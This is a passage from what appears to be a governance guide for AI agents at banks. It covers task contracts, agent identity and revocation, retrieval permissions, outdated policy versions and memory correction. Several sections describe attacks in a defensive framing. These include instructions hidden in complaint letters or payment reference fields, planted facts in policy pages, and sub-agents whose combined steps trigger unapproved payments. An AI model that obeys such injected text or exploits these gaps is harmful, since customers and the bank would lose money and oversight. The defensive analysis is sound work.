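- **I, input:** a failed payment with a faulty account number.
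- **A, acceptable outcomes:** a repair that the evidence supports, or a note explaining which evidence is missing.
- **V, verdict:** code checks that the amount and the payer have not changed and that the new number is in the directory, and a grader judges whether the note explains the repair accurately.
- **G, operating envelope:** limits on time, cost and tool calls, plus absolute prohibitions such as releasing a payment.

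Because A is a set, the agent can pass by repairing the payment or by properly declining to. Song also separates missing evidence from a verified negative. The agent can treat an account as closed if the directory confirms it, but not if the directory times out. Her contract labels each lookup as resolved, empty, failed or out of date. If required evidence is not resolved, the agent must decline or pass the case to a person and name the missing item.

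She demonstrated the rule with a small program that allocates electricity demand between two data centres. The program had 600 kilowatts to place. One site reported 400 kilowatts of capacity, and the other site's record was missing. Ordinary code treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence. When the second site did have zero capacity, both versions correctly reported the shortage. The test had three cases and used no language model, so it shows that software can enforce the distinction between a missing record and zero capacity, but not how often agents confuse the two.

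### Promises that depend on conditions

The assume-guarantee contracts of Xiao and colleagues, described earlier, take a third approach. A session satisfies the contract when

assumption → guarantee

is true, where the arrow means "if … then". The bank might assume that the day's directory update has loaded, and require that every account number in a repair appears in the directory. As with the missing staff list, the checker would record a failed update separately from a breach by the agent.

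This helps engineers find faults, and it could help a bank and its supplier agree who provides what, but it is a poor guide to what the bank owes its customers. An "if … then" statement is automatically true when the "if" part is false, so an agent cannot break its promise once the assumption has failed. A careless author could assume that "all case data are correct" and make it almost impossible to find the agent at fault. The operating domain in S(D) also describes conditions, but it requires the agent to notice when they no longer hold and stop. A bank can use both forms if it writes that requirement as a separate rule with no assumption attached.

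Software can also check formal rules against each other. Xiao and colleagues test whether all of an agent's contracts can hold at once. If one rule requires the agent to message the customer in every session and another forbids such messages, the test exposes the conflict. It may miss a conflict that arises only in certain cases. For example, it could allow both the ban and a duty to message customers about unresolved payments, because both rules hold in any session where every payment is resolved.

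### Tools chosen at run time

A⁺ is easy to check when the bank can list the agent's tools. But some companies now build agents on shared platforms where each session picks its own tools. Hsu and colleagues cite the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. For such platforms they propose a separate profile that sets a ceiling on every session. No session may exceed a stated tier without passing a gate, use a class of action outside a stated set, or reach data outside its authorised context. If one session breaks any of these limits, the platform's profile is false, and so is the profile of every agent that relies on the platform.

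Action classes help here because they do not depend on tool names. If the payments agent moved to such a platform and found a tool called "secure message", A⁻ would already prohibit it under A7. This works only if someone has classified the tool correctly and the agent can choose only from a controlled register. Song adds a rule that any tools or agents an agent creates as it works start with no privileges, and that something outside the model must grant any access.

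Institutions with old systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny in that case and ask for comments on whether the framework should accommodate it or record it as a gap. Their definition of U seems to settle the question, since it covers any deployment whose action boundary is unspecified.

### Actions that no sub-agent holds

Suppose the bank splits the work between two sub-agents, one that drafts repairs and one that writes notes. Neither can move money. But the bank also has an old overnight program that resubmits any failed payment whose file contains a complete repair and a note marked "ready". Together, the sub-agents can now trigger payments that no operator has approved.

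Song limits each sub-agent to actions that both its parent agent and the original caller could take. This stops privileges from growing as agents delegate, but it would not catch the overnight program, because every step was within the limits. Armesto and Kolb state more generally that permission for each step is necessary but not sufficient, so a sequence needs its own rules. For example, an institution may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment.

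A checker that remembers earlier steps can enforce some of these rules. Xiao and colleagues constructed four sequences in which every call was legitimate but the sequence broke a rule, such as a refund issued before the policy check. Their checker caught all four, while one that examined each call in isolation would by design have caught none. But a checker on the agent's tool calls does not cover the overnight program, so the bank has to test A⁻ on the whole system by looking for any payment sent without an operator's release. Hsu and colleagues likewise record the combined action as a separate class and test the whole system.

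### Rules that need judgement

Some rules cannot be written as tests on an agent's tool calls. "Take extra care with vulnerable customers" requires interpreting a customer's circumstances, and other rules need facts that the checker lacks. When Xiao and colleagues turned customer-service policies into contracts, they kept the 37 rules that software could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that needed facts from the company's database. In another test, on 571 recorded agent sessions, their method missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. Catching these required understanding the meaning of what happened rather than checking the procedure.

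Song gives such rules to an AI grader that experts have calibrated, and lets it return "indeterminate" when it cannot reach a conclusion. An indeterminate result on a safety rule counts as a failure. For a quality rule, the institution leaves the case out of the pass rate and reports it separately. Song uses code to check rules on safety, authority and missing evidence, because AI graders vary from run to run and can share the agent's biases. She also has at least two experts independently label a sample of cases, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the rule is ambiguous.

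Describing an agent also takes judgement. Hsu and colleagues don't yet know how consistently different reviewers will assign tiers and action classes, and they plan to test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

The bank could narrow the rule on vulnerable customers so that code can check it, by requiring the agent to stop whenever a customer's record carries a vulnerability flag. The narrower rule would miss vulnerable customers whom staff have not flagged, leaving the operator who reviews the repair as their only safeguard.

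## Identity: which agent acted, and on whose authority

The payments agent's boundary requires an operator to release every payment with her own credential. The bank can enforce this only if its systems can tell the operator from the agent. A credential is what a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, key or digital certificate. After any action, the bank needs to know which agent acted, for whom, and what authority that person had given it.

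*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things "the agent" can mean: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running copy, and the authority a person has delegated to it. A bank may run hundreds of copies of one configured agent at once, so if one misbehaves, knowing the model's name does little to identify which one.

### One request, from employee to payment system

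Suppose the bank splits its payments agent in two. A coordinating agent sorts the failed payments, and a sub-agent drafts the repair for one payment at a time. Maria Okafor, a payments operator, asks the coordinating agent to work through the overnight failures.

Each agent presents its own certificate, which identifies the software, and a token, which specifies whom the agent is acting for and what it may do. The token is a short signed message from the bank's authorisation server.

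| Step | What the caller presents | What the receiving system logs |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor asks the coordinating agent | Her own login, which also lets her release payments | Okafor made request 5518 at 09:02 |
| The coordinating agent calls the sub-agent | Its certificate, and a ten-minute token to read failed payments and write notes for Okafor | Coordinator copy 3 passed on payment 7301 for Okafor, under request 5518 |
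| The sub-agent calls the payment system | Its certificate, and a five-minute token to read payment 7301 and write one note on it for Okafor | Sub-agent copy 14, called by coordinator copy 3, read payment 7301 and added a note for Okafor, under request 5518 |
| Okafor releases the repaired payment | Her own login | Okafor released payment 7301 at 09:20 |

If the repair is wrong, an investigator can trace the work from the payment system's log back to one copy of one agent and to Okafor's request. The investigator can also see that a person released the payment.

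Now suppose both agents share a service account (a login for software) called payments-svc with the overnight program that resubmits payments. The payment system's log shows only that payments-svc read payment 7301 and added a note. An investigator can't tell whether the sub-agent, the overnight program or an engineer who knew the password added the note, whether the work was for Okafor, or whether anyone authorised it. Matching times against the agent platform's log may help, but not if several copies of the sub-agent were working at that moment. The account also has every permission that any of its users needs, so the sub-agent can resubmit payments. If the bank disables the account to stop the sub-agent, it also stops the overnight program.

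Lending the agents Okafor's login is arguably worse, because the log would then name the wrong actor. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that every later log would attribute the agent's action to the person. They work for a company that builds controls for agents, but the point follows from how logins work. The log would show that Okafor both added the note and released the payment, and the bank could no longer prove that a person had approved anything.

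### How well organisations can tell agents from people

The most direct evidence comes from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a survey of 228 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026 for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Only 32% said their organisation could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), left out "very" when it reported the other 68%, a group that may include organisations that can usually tell the difference. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or to whoever started them, although only 25% agreed strongly.

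The answers about accounts make the difficulty plausible. Of the respondents, 43% used shared or generic service accounts, 31% ran agents under a person's identity, and 36% gave agents their own identities. Respondents could report more than one arrangement. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The sample wasn't limited to regulated institutions.

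Other surveys by the Alliance had similar results. In one commissioned by the vendor Strata Identity, 84% of organisations doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls (Cloud Security Alliance, February 2026). In another, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about (Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026). All these figures are self-assessments. A bank can get better evidence by having staff and agents perform similar tasks in a test system, then asking an investigator to identify who did each task using only the logs.

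Customers' own agents are harder to identify. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that an organisation may be unable to tell a customer from an agent she has given her password to. The bank's contracts with its suppliers cannot solve this problem.

### Narrowing authority at each step

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access it needs for its task. This is difficult for an agent because nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists this as an open question. The operating boundary gives the bank a partial answer by limiting what an agent may ever do, and each token can grant narrower access within that limit.

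The bank can apply Song's rule that authority must not grow through delegation, and narrow it further to the task at hand. If P is the set of actions that each party may take, the sub-agent's authority on this task is

P(Okafor) ∩ P(coordinating agent) ∩ P(sub-agent) ∩ P(task)

where ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. Okafor may release payments but neither agent may, so releasing payments drops out. The rule also protects the bank from its own employees. Suppose the coordinating agent can read every customer's record, but Okafor may not open the accounts of colleagues who bank there. If the bank checked only the agent's permissions, she could ask the agent to read a colleague's account for her. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

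OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on someone's behalf, handles a single step of delegation well but not a chain, according to Otsuka and colleagues. A 2020 extension can list the earlier agents in a token, but it requires the receiving system to base access decisions only on the person and the current agent. The bank's authorisation server therefore has to apply the formula each time it issues a token. It can do this when every agent is the bank's own, but when a supplier's agent creates sub-agents on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to do the narrowing.

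### Short lives, and a link to the approved deployment

Many agents start out with an API key, a fixed string that gives access to a service. NIST notes that the key doesn't prove who is using it, and that developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A token that expires in five minutes gives a thief much less time to use it. The DPoP standard also requires the caller to prove, with each request, that it holds a private key tied to the token, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

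Neither measure helps if an attacker obtains the key that signs the tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack, cited by NIST, in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The NIST and CISA guidance makes cloud providers responsible for protecting signing keys and issuing tokens securely, while customers manage access policies and review permissions.

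A credential should also be tied to the deployment that the bank approved. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running software, supports this through attestation. Before issuing a short-lived certificate, a trusted service checks facts about the program that the program can't choose for itself, such as where it is running and under which account. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that this authenticates the container, not its content. If someone rewrote the sub-agent's instructions, it might still receive a valid certificate.

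The bank can close part of this gap by registering a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions, tool list and model version, and having its authorisation server refuse a token if the running deployment doesn't match. If a supplier hosts the model, the bank can usually compare only the version name that the supplier reports, so it would miss an unannounced change under the same name.

### Stopping an agent during a long task

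Suppose the coordinating agent is three hours into a backlog when staff notice bad repairs and order it to stop. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether it is still valid. If the authorisation server takes time *d* to stop issuing tokens to an agent, and each token lasts for time *L*, the longest the agent can keep starting new actions is

R = d + L

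With *d* at 30 seconds and *L* at five minutes, R is five and a half minutes. Ten copies each writing four notes a minute could add 220 notes in that time.

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a faster design, in which software checks a stop switch before authorising each action, so revocation takes effect at the next action. The check delays every request, and if the checking service fails, their system refuses all actions. For payments, that is probably better than allowing unchecked actions. A hospital might decide differently for an agent that staff rely on to retrieve urgent test results.

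Long tasks also need new tokens as the old ones expire. If the server renews them automatically, the agent in effect holds a permanent credential. At each renewal, the server should check that Okafor still has her role and that the deployment is still approved. Revocation must also cover the sub-agents, because they hold their own tokens. It doesn't undo earlier actions, so notes already written remain until somebody removes them.

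### Which standards are settled

An institution can build most of this today for agents within its own systems. Chains that cross organisations depend on unfinished work.

| Standard or guidance | Body | Status | Use for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF, which sets internet standards | Settled | Acting for a person within stated limits |
| DPoP | IETF | Settled | Making a stolen token useless on its own |
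| OpenID Connect | OpenID Foundation | Settled | Confirming which person signed in |
| SPIFFE | Open-source project | In production use | Identifying each running copy |
| WIMSE | IETF | In development | Carrying software's identity between systems |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF | In development | Carrying the original request's limits along a chain of calls |
| On-behalf-of flows for agents | OpenID Foundation | Proposal | Recording that an agent acted for a person |
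| Token protection guidelines | NIST | Final, September 2026 | Protecting keys, checking tokens and revoking them |
| Agent identity practice guide | NIST | Planned | Worked examples that institutions can copy |

An IETF draft may have little backing, since anyone can submit one, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft by one person at a security company, had no formal standing at the IETF and was due to expire on 6 October 2026. It still identifies a practical problem with OAuth, whose logs and revocation apply to the registered application. A bank that registers one application for twenty agents may therefore be unable to stop one agent without stopping them all. Otsuka and colleagues found that a broader draft on agent identity, also an individual submission, had unfinished security sections. They concluded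 that the OpenID Foundation's proposal relies on a way of asking people for consent that cannot keep up with autonomous agents.

In October 2026 NIST published guidance setting out ten tenets, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST accepts that current standards do not fully meet every tenet. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments in November, according to the centre's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

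Experts disagree about whether to extend the existing standards or start again. Otsuka and colleagues argue that designers must build identity for agents from first principles. Ryan Galluzzo, NIST's digital identity lead, says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that most respondents to NIST preferred to extend existing standards. Extending them seems enough for a bank running its own agents, since the hardest gaps concern long chains and other organisations' agents. It may not be enough for a bank whose suppliers' agents call one another.

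### Identity terms and their tests

The institution can apply these terms to its own engineers and to suppliers. The time limits are examples.

| Term | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | No other agent, program or person uses the agent's credential, and each running copy has its own number. | Pick 20 agent actions from the payment system's log. An investigator must name the agent, the copy and the employee behind each one. |
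| Named owner | One employee answers for the agent and can order it to stop. A successor takes over before she leaves. | Compare the register of agents with the staff directory and the list of active credentials. Any agent without a current owner fails, and so does any credential without a registered agent. |
| Disclosure of sub-agents | Before use, the builder lists each kind of sub-agent, what it can reach and which company runs it. The system records every copy it creates. | Run sample tasks and compare the list with the certificates that appear in the logs. |
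| No borrowed human login | The agent never holds or uses an employee's password, session or personal key. | Search the agent's environment for staff credentials. Then run a task for a test employee who is signed out, and check that no log shows her signing in. |
| Maximum revocation time | The institution can cut off an agent and its sub-agents within two minutes without stopping anything else. | Revoke the agent during a long task and time the last successful call by each copy. |

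If access must end within two minutes of being revoked, five-minute tokens are too long-lived unless the receiving system also checks for revocation. In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 7% said they had no clear way to do so. Timing a real revocation would show whether the confident respondents are right.

The ban on borrowed logins is easy to break by accident. NIST describes a common arrangement in which people install agents on their own computers and let them use local accounts. An employee who does this to tidy spreadsheets may not realise that the agent can open everything she can.

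The disclosure test also misses a supplier's sub-agent that receives customer data but never connects to the bank's systems, because it leaves nothing in the bank's logs. To detect such sub-agents, the bank needs the supplier's records and a right to inspect them.

### What identity cannot show

The sub-agent could have a valid certificate, a narrow and unexpired token, and a complete log, and still get the repair wrong by picking the wrong J. Patel from the customer's saved payees. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same model can respond differently to identical input, so proof of an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior. A valid credential also does not show that the agent is following Okafor's request. A fraudster could hide an instruction in a payment's reference field, and the sub-agent could act on it under the same certificate.

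The term "trust levels" can obscure this limit. Sharif proposes five such levels for agents, which grade how much assurance an issuer can give about an agent's identity. An agent at the top level could still routinely draft bad repairs. Oswal and Cadeddu write that a proven identity with no policy attached "is a label". The bank still has to decide which actions to permit, and it needs the identity to apply that decision to the right agent. Without the identity, the bank also couldn't attribute each bad repair to the agent that drafted it or calculate any agent's error rate.

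## Retrieval and memory: what an agent may read and keep

An agent with a valid credential can still act on the wrong information. It might follow a policy that the bank has replaced, read a file that its user is not allowed to open, or reuse a customer note that is months out of date. An institution therefore needs contract terms on what an agent may retrieve and save.

### From query to citation

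Suppose the customer with the duplicate £30 fee is called Helen Marsh. The refund agent is working on her letter for a complaints handler and needs the bank's rule on refunds. The model outputs a search request, such as "time limit for refunding a duplicate late-payment fee".

The retrieval software first uses the agent's token to work out which documents both the agent and the complaints handler may open, and it searches only those. Most systems have already split every document into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software turns the query into an embedding too and finds the closest passages. Many systems also match keywords. The software then ranks the results and inserts the best few into the model's context, all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. Each passage should come with a label giving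 its document, version and dates, so that the model can cite the passages behind a proposed refund.

A program can confirm that the agent received a passage it cites, but not easily that the passage supports the refund, because a model can cite the right policy and misread the limit in it. A person, or an AI grader of the kind Song proposes, has to check a sample of cases for such errors.

### Approved sources and access rights

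Armesto and Kolb want the written rules for a task to specify the acceptable evidence, how the agent must track where its sources come from, and which source prevails when sources conflict. For the refund agent, the bank might approve the fee policy, the tariff and the customer's account record, and exclude staff chat and the internal wiki. It might add that the policy prevails over an email from a manager. Mayer Brown advises banks to put similar limits in the supplier agreement by naming the data, systems and accounts an agent may use.

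US bank examiners are paying particular attention to whether AI tools use information they were never authorised to access, according to Quartz (2026). Retrieval makes this easy to get wrong because the search index is a copy of the source text. An engineer usually builds the index with an account that can read everything, and the original permissions are lost unless someone designs the index to keep them.

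When the software applies those permissions also matters. If it ranks all documents and then discards the forbidden ones, the agent may be left with nothing useful, and the number of discarded results can reveal that a secret document exists. Inserting everything and telling the model not to reveal the forbidden text is worse, since that text is already in the context. Filtering before the search avoids these problems, but it can slow the search, and each passage must be stored with its document's current permissions. If the index updates overnight, an employee who lost access at 09:00 can still read the document through the agent all day. For sensitive documents, the software should check permissions with the source system on every search.

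A hospital may need a stricter design, because a billing agent that searches for a procedure code could retrieve a psychiatrist's note that mentions the same procedure. A separate index that holds only billing fields is safer than a filter over full patient files, because a failed filter could expose clinical notes that the index doesn't contain.

### A superseded refund policy

Under version 6 of the bank's fee policy, customers had 60 days to claim back a duplicate fee. Version 7 replaced it on 1 October and gave them 120 days. The bank charged Marsh the second fee on 6 August, and the agent reads her letter on 20 October, 75 days later. Both versions are in the index. Version 6 and her letter both use the phrase "duplicate late-payment fee", while version 7 refers to "repeated charges", so the search ranks version 6 first. The agent concludes that she is too late and drafts a refusal for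 the complaints handler to send.

Before the harness saves any draft that grants or refuses a refund, a small program looks up every policy passage in the agent's context in the policy team's register. Here, it finds that version 6 ended on 30 September and blocks the draft under the bank's freshness rule. The harness removes the old passage, and the agent searches again among current versions, finds the 120-day limit and proposes a £30 refund. If the register doesn't respond, the case goes to a person. The program also checks passages the agent doesn't cite, because a model can cite version 7 while using the limit from version 6.

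*VersionRAG* (2025) calls this problem version conflation. In its example, someone asks about a function in one version of a programming tool, and the search returns conflicting passages from three versions about whether the function is still supported.

Always choosing the newest version would not solve the problem, because some questions concern the past. A more precise rule accepts a passage only if

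from ≤ r < to  and  n − c ≤ M

Here "from" and "to" are the dates when the version takes effect and ends, r is the date the question concerns, n is the present time, c is when the bank last compared its copy with the original, and M is the longest gap it accepts between c and n. For Marsh's deadline, r is 20 October, so only version 7 qualifies. When the agent checks whether £30 was the right amount, r is 6 August, so it needs the tariff that applied then. The limit M catches outdated copies. Without it, a version that the policy team withdrew at 09:00 would look current until the index updated overnight.

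Ordinary similarity search often returns outdated text. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, stored every version of 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date cut this to 5%.

Sorting the results helped much less when a language model had to answer from the top five. With no dates on the passages, sorting reduced one model's accuracy from 56% to 33% and raised another's only from 61% to 68%. The old versions were still in the context, contradicting the new ones. In a controlled comparison, two methods returned the same first result for every question, but one left old versions lower down the list. The first model scored 33% with that method and 98% with the one that removed old versions. When Murshed showed the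 year on each passage, both models scored 94% to 96%, whether or not the results were sorted.

Showing dates takes almost no effort, but it works only if the dates are right. The test also used single sentences about public figures and organisations. Two versions of a bank's policy share much more of their wording, so the bank should measure its own error rate. It could copy the design of *ContextNest* (2026), which uses outdated versions of six documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asks one question about each fact. The paper compares searches of current documents only with searches that also reach the archive. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses invented company policies and adds questions about the rule on a past date. It also includes newer chat messages that contradict the official policy, to test whether the search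 ranks a recent mistake above an authoritative source.

### Text that outsiders wrote

Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions by outsiders in text the agent reads, such as a complaint letter or a payment reference. The model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's letter as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat them differently. Steptoe notes that the OCC regards prompt injection as a distinct concern where agents can reach sensitive information or execute transactions.

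Treating retrieved text as data means that nothing in it can change the agent's task, tools or limits. The simplest defence is to label outside text and instruct the model not to obey it, but this again depends on the model. A stronger defence is to have a separate model with no tools read the letter and fill in a form with the account number, the date and the disputed amount. The agent that holds the tools sees only the form. This requires an extra model call for each letter and loses detail, because the form may have no field for Marsh's explanation that she was in hospital when the payment was due. Adding a free-text field would let instructions through again. Someone also has to check the values, since a letter can contain a false account number.

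Planted facts need different defences from planted instructions. If an attacker edits a policy page to raise the refund limit to £5,000, the page contains no instruction for the agent to ignore. The bank has to control who can edit an approved source, require a second person to approve changes, and keep a digital fingerprint of each approved version so that the retrieval software can reject anything else. These steps also delay urgent corrections.

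One wrong item can make an agent much less accurate, even when the agent also has the right evidence. In tests for *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent using the memory system Mem0 answered 70% of questions correctly when it retrieved only the factual evidence. Accuracy fell to 36% when it also retrieved a conflicting memory, and to 6% when it retrieved only the memory. *MemSyco-Bench* studied misleading memories rather than attacks, but text that an attacker plants would reach the model in the same way.

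### Provenance, and what the retrieval terms cost

Provenance is the record of where a passage came from and how it reached the model. In *AGL-1*, a conceptual model with no empirical test, Sure (2026) proposes recording at least the query, who made it, the access decision and its reason, and the identity and version of each source for every search. This record is most useful after a mistake. Legal 500 reports the OCC's suggestion that a bank may identify everyone affected by an error and assess the harm to each. If the refund agent had refused claims under version 6 for three weeks, the bank could list every case in which the agent retrieved that version after 1 October.

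| Term | Requirement | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | The agent searches only listed sources, and each has an owner. | Put a unique false fact in an unlisted wiki page and ask the agent about it. | Staff must maintain the list, and the agent misses useful informal knowledge. |
| Access at search time | The software applies the user's current rights before it ranks results. | Remove a test employee's access to a document, then have her ask about it immediately. | Searches may be slower, and every passage needs up-to-date permissions. |
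| Freshness | No action relies on a passage outside its dates or on a copy that is too old. | Retire a test policy at midday and ask a question that it used to answer. | Cases stop when the register is down or a date is missing. |
| Provenance | The bank can recover the exact text behind any decision. | Ask for the passages behind a refund from three months ago. | The bank has another store of personal data to protect. |
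| Text as data | Retrieved text cannot change the task, tools or limits. | Put harmless test instructions in letters and check that the agent's tool calls stay the same. | Each letter may need an extra model call, and some detail is lost. |

### Four places where information persists

These retrieval rules can't stop an agent from using a rule it saved earlier. *From Agentic Harness to Evidence Harness*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium platform and not official guidance, gives the example of a compliance agent that sends large cases to a person for review. Staff lowered the threshold from €50,000 to €20,000, but the agent kept using the old figure, which remained in a summary of its earlier work. The post recommends keeping each fact in one authoritative place.

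An agent's information can persist in four places, and the institution corrects each of them differently.

| Place | Example | How long it lasts | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Marsh's letter and the retrieved policy | Until the task ends | Remove the passage or end the task |
| Saved notes | "Reversed a fee for this customer in March" | Until a person or a rule removes the note | Replace, mark or delete the entry |
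| Customer record | Her address in the bank's customer system | As long as the bank's record-keeping rules require | Staff amend it under existing procedures |
| Learned changes to the model | A model that a supplier trained further on past complaints | As long as that version is in use | Retrain the model or return to an earlier version |

The customer record should remain the authority for anything it contains, so the simplest rule for an address is that the agent looks it up each time and never saves it. This requires an extra lookup. Notes are more useful for facts that have no official field, such as a customer's preference for afternoon calls.

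Learned changes are the hardest to correct, because nobody can find one address inside a model and remove it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested an intermediate approach, in which software processes documents in advance into a form the model can load directly. Some of the experiments used patient records. To correct the processed text, the researchers supplied updates as retrieved passages. The search ranked the right update first at every collection size tested. Yet on questions that required two connected facts, accuracy was at least 64 points lower than with the full text, although the researchers think the model's limited reasoning may explain part of the gap. A hospital that corrects a patient's allergy should probably rebuild such a memory rather than rely on retrieved updates.

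### A new address beside the old one

Suppose the refund agent does save addresses. In March it noted that Marsh wanted letters sent to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds. In September she moved to Bristol and proved her identity at a branch, and staff amended her customer record. On its next task for her, the agent added a note with the new address, but nothing removed the old note. In November the agent drafts another letter. Its memory search returns both notes, and it uses the Leeds address. The complaints handler finds the draft plausible and sends it, and the new occupant of 14 Mill Lane learns about Marsh's late payments.

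Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one untrue without contradicting it outright. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, compared new information with the three closest existing entries. The outdated entry was among those three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these outdated entries for updating. Even when it later retrieved the new information, it wrongly answered 56% of direct questions about whether the old fact still held.

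The strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the whole history without a separate memory system and scored 55.2% overall. When the new remark concerned the same attribute as the old one, such as where the user lives, the model correctly answered 92% of direct questions about whether the old fact was still true. It resisted only 30% of requests that took the old fact for granted. A complaints handler would make that kind of request by asking for "a letter to Mrs Marsh in Leeds" after she had moved. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better.

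A change to one entry can also make others unreliable. Marsh's move should cast doubt on a note that she prefers the Leeds branch, even though she never mentioned the branch. Chao and colleagues found that nearly every system handled such indirect conflicts worse than direct ones. Their defence, CUPMEM, searches for affected entries when new information arrives and decides whether each one is still active, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With the same small underlying model, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. However, it scored only 32% to 43% on everyday requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, such as a request to draft Marsh's next letter. Asking an agent to double-check is no substitute, because in *MemSyco-Bench* the follow-up question "Are you sure?" reduced accuracy by 22.0% to 46.3% on tasks involving personal memories.

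### Correcting an entry

Sure lists the fields that a memory entry needs, including its owner, source, access scope, correction history and expiry date. With such fields, Marsh's two notes would look like this:

| Field | Old note | New note |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Letters to 14 Mill Lane, Leeds | Letters to 3 Harbour Road, Bristol |
| Source | Marsh's letter, 4 March | Customer record, amended 15 September |
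| Owner | Complaints team | Complaints team |
| Who may read it | Investigators only | Agents and staff working on Marsh's cases |
| Status | Superseded by the new note | Active |
| Expires | 15 March 2027 | 15 March 2027, unless staff confirm it |

The bank could instead overwrite the old note, so the model has no contradiction to resolve. But the software has to recognise that both notes describe the same fact. When Murshed matched entries by exact name, the right version came first 97% of the time, but only 17% of the time when later statements shortened the names. A bank can avoid much of this problem by storing every note under a customer number and a type of fact.

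Overwriting also destroys evidence. *MoM* (2026) warns that if a wrong entry overwrites a correct one, the system cannot recover the original from its memory. In one of Murshed's tests, a language model decided which stored facts a new statement had made untrue. The smaller of the two models he tried deleted facts about people the statement did not mention, and for 13% of the facts no version remained in the search results.

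Other systems keep the old entry and mark it. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how the memory system Zep puts an end date on a conflicting fact instead of deleting it. In an example from *MindMemOS* (2026), the system retrieved two conflicting entries together and the model answered from the older one. After the system archived the older entry and linked it to its replacement, the model gave the expected answer. Searches also have to use the marks, though. Murshed found that Graphiti, the open-source software behind Zep, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts correctly, but its default search ignored the marks. The default search returned the current fact first 35% of the time, compared with 83% when the search used them.

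The benchmark behind the *MindMemOS* example always treats the latest statement as true. A bank can't use that rule, because a fraudster could write in with a new address for Marsh. The agent should save an address only from the amended customer record. If a letter conflicts with the record, the agent should mark the address as uncertain and leave the letter for staff to check.

### Expiry, deletion and rollback

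*AMA* (2026) instructs its memory agent to delete an entry only when the user explicitly asks. That protects useful notes, but a regulated institution cannot rely on this rule alone, because data protection law in the EU and UK forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A bank can set an expiry date for each type of note, perhaps six months for contact preferences and a few days for details of an open case. However, the agent will then also forget things that are still true. If a note that a customer is deaf expires, the agent may suggest that staff phone her, so staff need to review notes like this before they expire.

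Deleting a note has to remove every copy of it. Its text may survive in the search index, in a backup and in summaries that the agent wrote later. Each summary should therefore list the notes it draws on, so that deleting a note triggers a rewrite of the summary.

Rollback means returning memory to an earlier state. Suppose a faulty update causes the agent to save wrong notes for two days. Restoring the whole store from an earlier copy removes them, but it also undoes any valid corrections made in those two days and brings back notes that the bank deleted at customers' request. The bank needs a list of corrections and deletions to reapply before the agent uses the store again. Restoring individual entries from their correction history is more precise, but someone has to identify the bad ones first. Either way, the bank may have to repeat some of its tests.

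### Erasure rights and the duty to keep records

Suppose Marsh closes her account and asks the bank to erase her data. Data protection law gives her that right in many circumstances, but it exempts data the bank has a legal duty to keep. British banks must generally keep identity checks and transaction records for five years after a customer relationship ends, and the FCA requires them to keep complaint records for at least three years. The bank has no such duty to keep a note that she prefers afternoon calls, so it should delete the note.

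A note that influenced a decision is harder to classify. If the agent recommended against a refund partly because it had noted a reversal in March, the bank may need that note to explain the outcome to an ombudsman. Leaving it in memory would let the agent keep using it. The bank can copy the note into that decision's evidence record, which the agent can't search, set a deletion date for the copy, and remove the original from memory. Murshed also warns against overwriting when the history itself is the record, as in audit and compliance.

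American hospitals handle corrections similarly. Under HIPAA, a patient can ask a hospital to amend her record, and the hospital must at least link the amendment to the entry it affects, but it does not have to delete the original. An agent that retrieves the original without the amendment would give a doctor the error the patient had corrected.

### Keeping customers apart

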